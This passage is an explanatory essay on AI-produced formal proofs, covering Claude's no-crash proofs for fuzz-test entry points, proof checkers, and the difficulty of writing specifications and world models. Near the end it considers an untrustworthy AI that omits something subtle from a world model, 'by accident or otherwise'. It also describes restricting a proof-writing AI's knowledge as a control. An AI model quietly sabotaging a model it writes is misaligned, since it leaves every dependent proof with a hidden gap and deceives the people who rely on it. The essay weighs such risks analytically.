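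The project turned existing tests into proofs. Many libraries come with small programs for fuzz testing, which feeds a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 such programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for the specified inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of different files below that size has more than 150 million digits. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

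The proofs are about the compiled code, the instructions that a processor carries out, so they don't rely on the compiler that produced it. They do assume that the processor and operating system behave as modelled. The processor was RISC-V, which has a fairly simple instruction set. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a similar kind of proof for a complete program on x86, which is harder to model but much more widely used.

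*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the length of Claude's proofs for the libraries at a billion lines. People will never read these proofs and don't need to. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense along the way. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker can be as short as a few hundred lines.

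This removes much of the work of finding proofs, which was the main reason engineers seldom attempted them. AI could probably now prove the emergency brake's controller correct at a reasonable cost, along with narrow claims such as "changing an object's label never erases its past positions". The comparison with seL4 makes AI look slightly better than it is, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification says, which is much more than proving that it doesn't crash.

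"Doesn't crash" is also an unusually easy requirement to write, because it applies to almost any program. A library that opened every photograph as a grey rectangle would satisfy it. The environment was easy to specify too, because people designed the processor and wrote down what each instruction does, whereas no one has written an equivalent description of a street. Even an AI system that is excellent at proofs therefore can't prove that a camera network detects pedestrians, because it has no definition of a correct detection to start from. It also can't prove false claims, such as the 36 robustness requirements for traffic sign networks that already have counterexamples.

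Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They write for a formal verification company, so they have an interest in saying that the job still needs experts, but the 123 libraries support their conclusion.

### Whether AI could write the specifications and models too

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help with specifications by looking for cases in which two drafts disagree. Suppose one draft for the emergency brake says "stay at least 5 metres from every obstacle" and another says "never touch an obstacle". The AI might find two cases that only the second draft allows: a car waiting two metres behind another in a queue, and a car passing a pedestrian at 20 metres per second with ten centimetres to spare. A person still has to decide how the car should behave. Here,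 an engineer would see that neither draft is right and write one in which the required distance depends on speed.

World models could improve in a similar way if language models wrote them as programs that experts can read and correct, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose. An AI system writing a world model for taxiing might well have included the aircraft's shadow, which made Boeing's taxiing network steer erratically.

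However, if the AI left the shadow out, the model could still pass every check until someone compared it with real-world data. A faulty proof, by contrast, fails its check within moments. Testing the model in rare conditions such as snow takes a great deal of data, and although AI can sort that data faster, it can't make those conditions occur more often.

The AI that writes the model may also be untrustworthy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest producing proofs with an AI system trained only on mathematics and computer science, so that it knows too little about the outside world to do much damage. An AI system that models cities or diseases can't be restricted this way, because it has to know about them. If it left out something subtle, by accident or otherwise, every proof based on its model would have the same gap.

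Ammann accepts that the benefit depends on how reliable and well-intentioned the AI systems are. She writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit carefully. Part of ARIA's programme is meant to help them with tools that point out hidden assumptions and awkward cases.

Dickson predicted that AI would give major help with modelling only once it was superhuman, and that this would be too late. Omohundro was more hopeful and cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. Those forecasts were right, if anything too cautious. But the successes of 2026 were in mathematics and software, where a program can check the answer, so we can't yet infer from them whether AI can model a street or a human cell well enough to support a guarantee.
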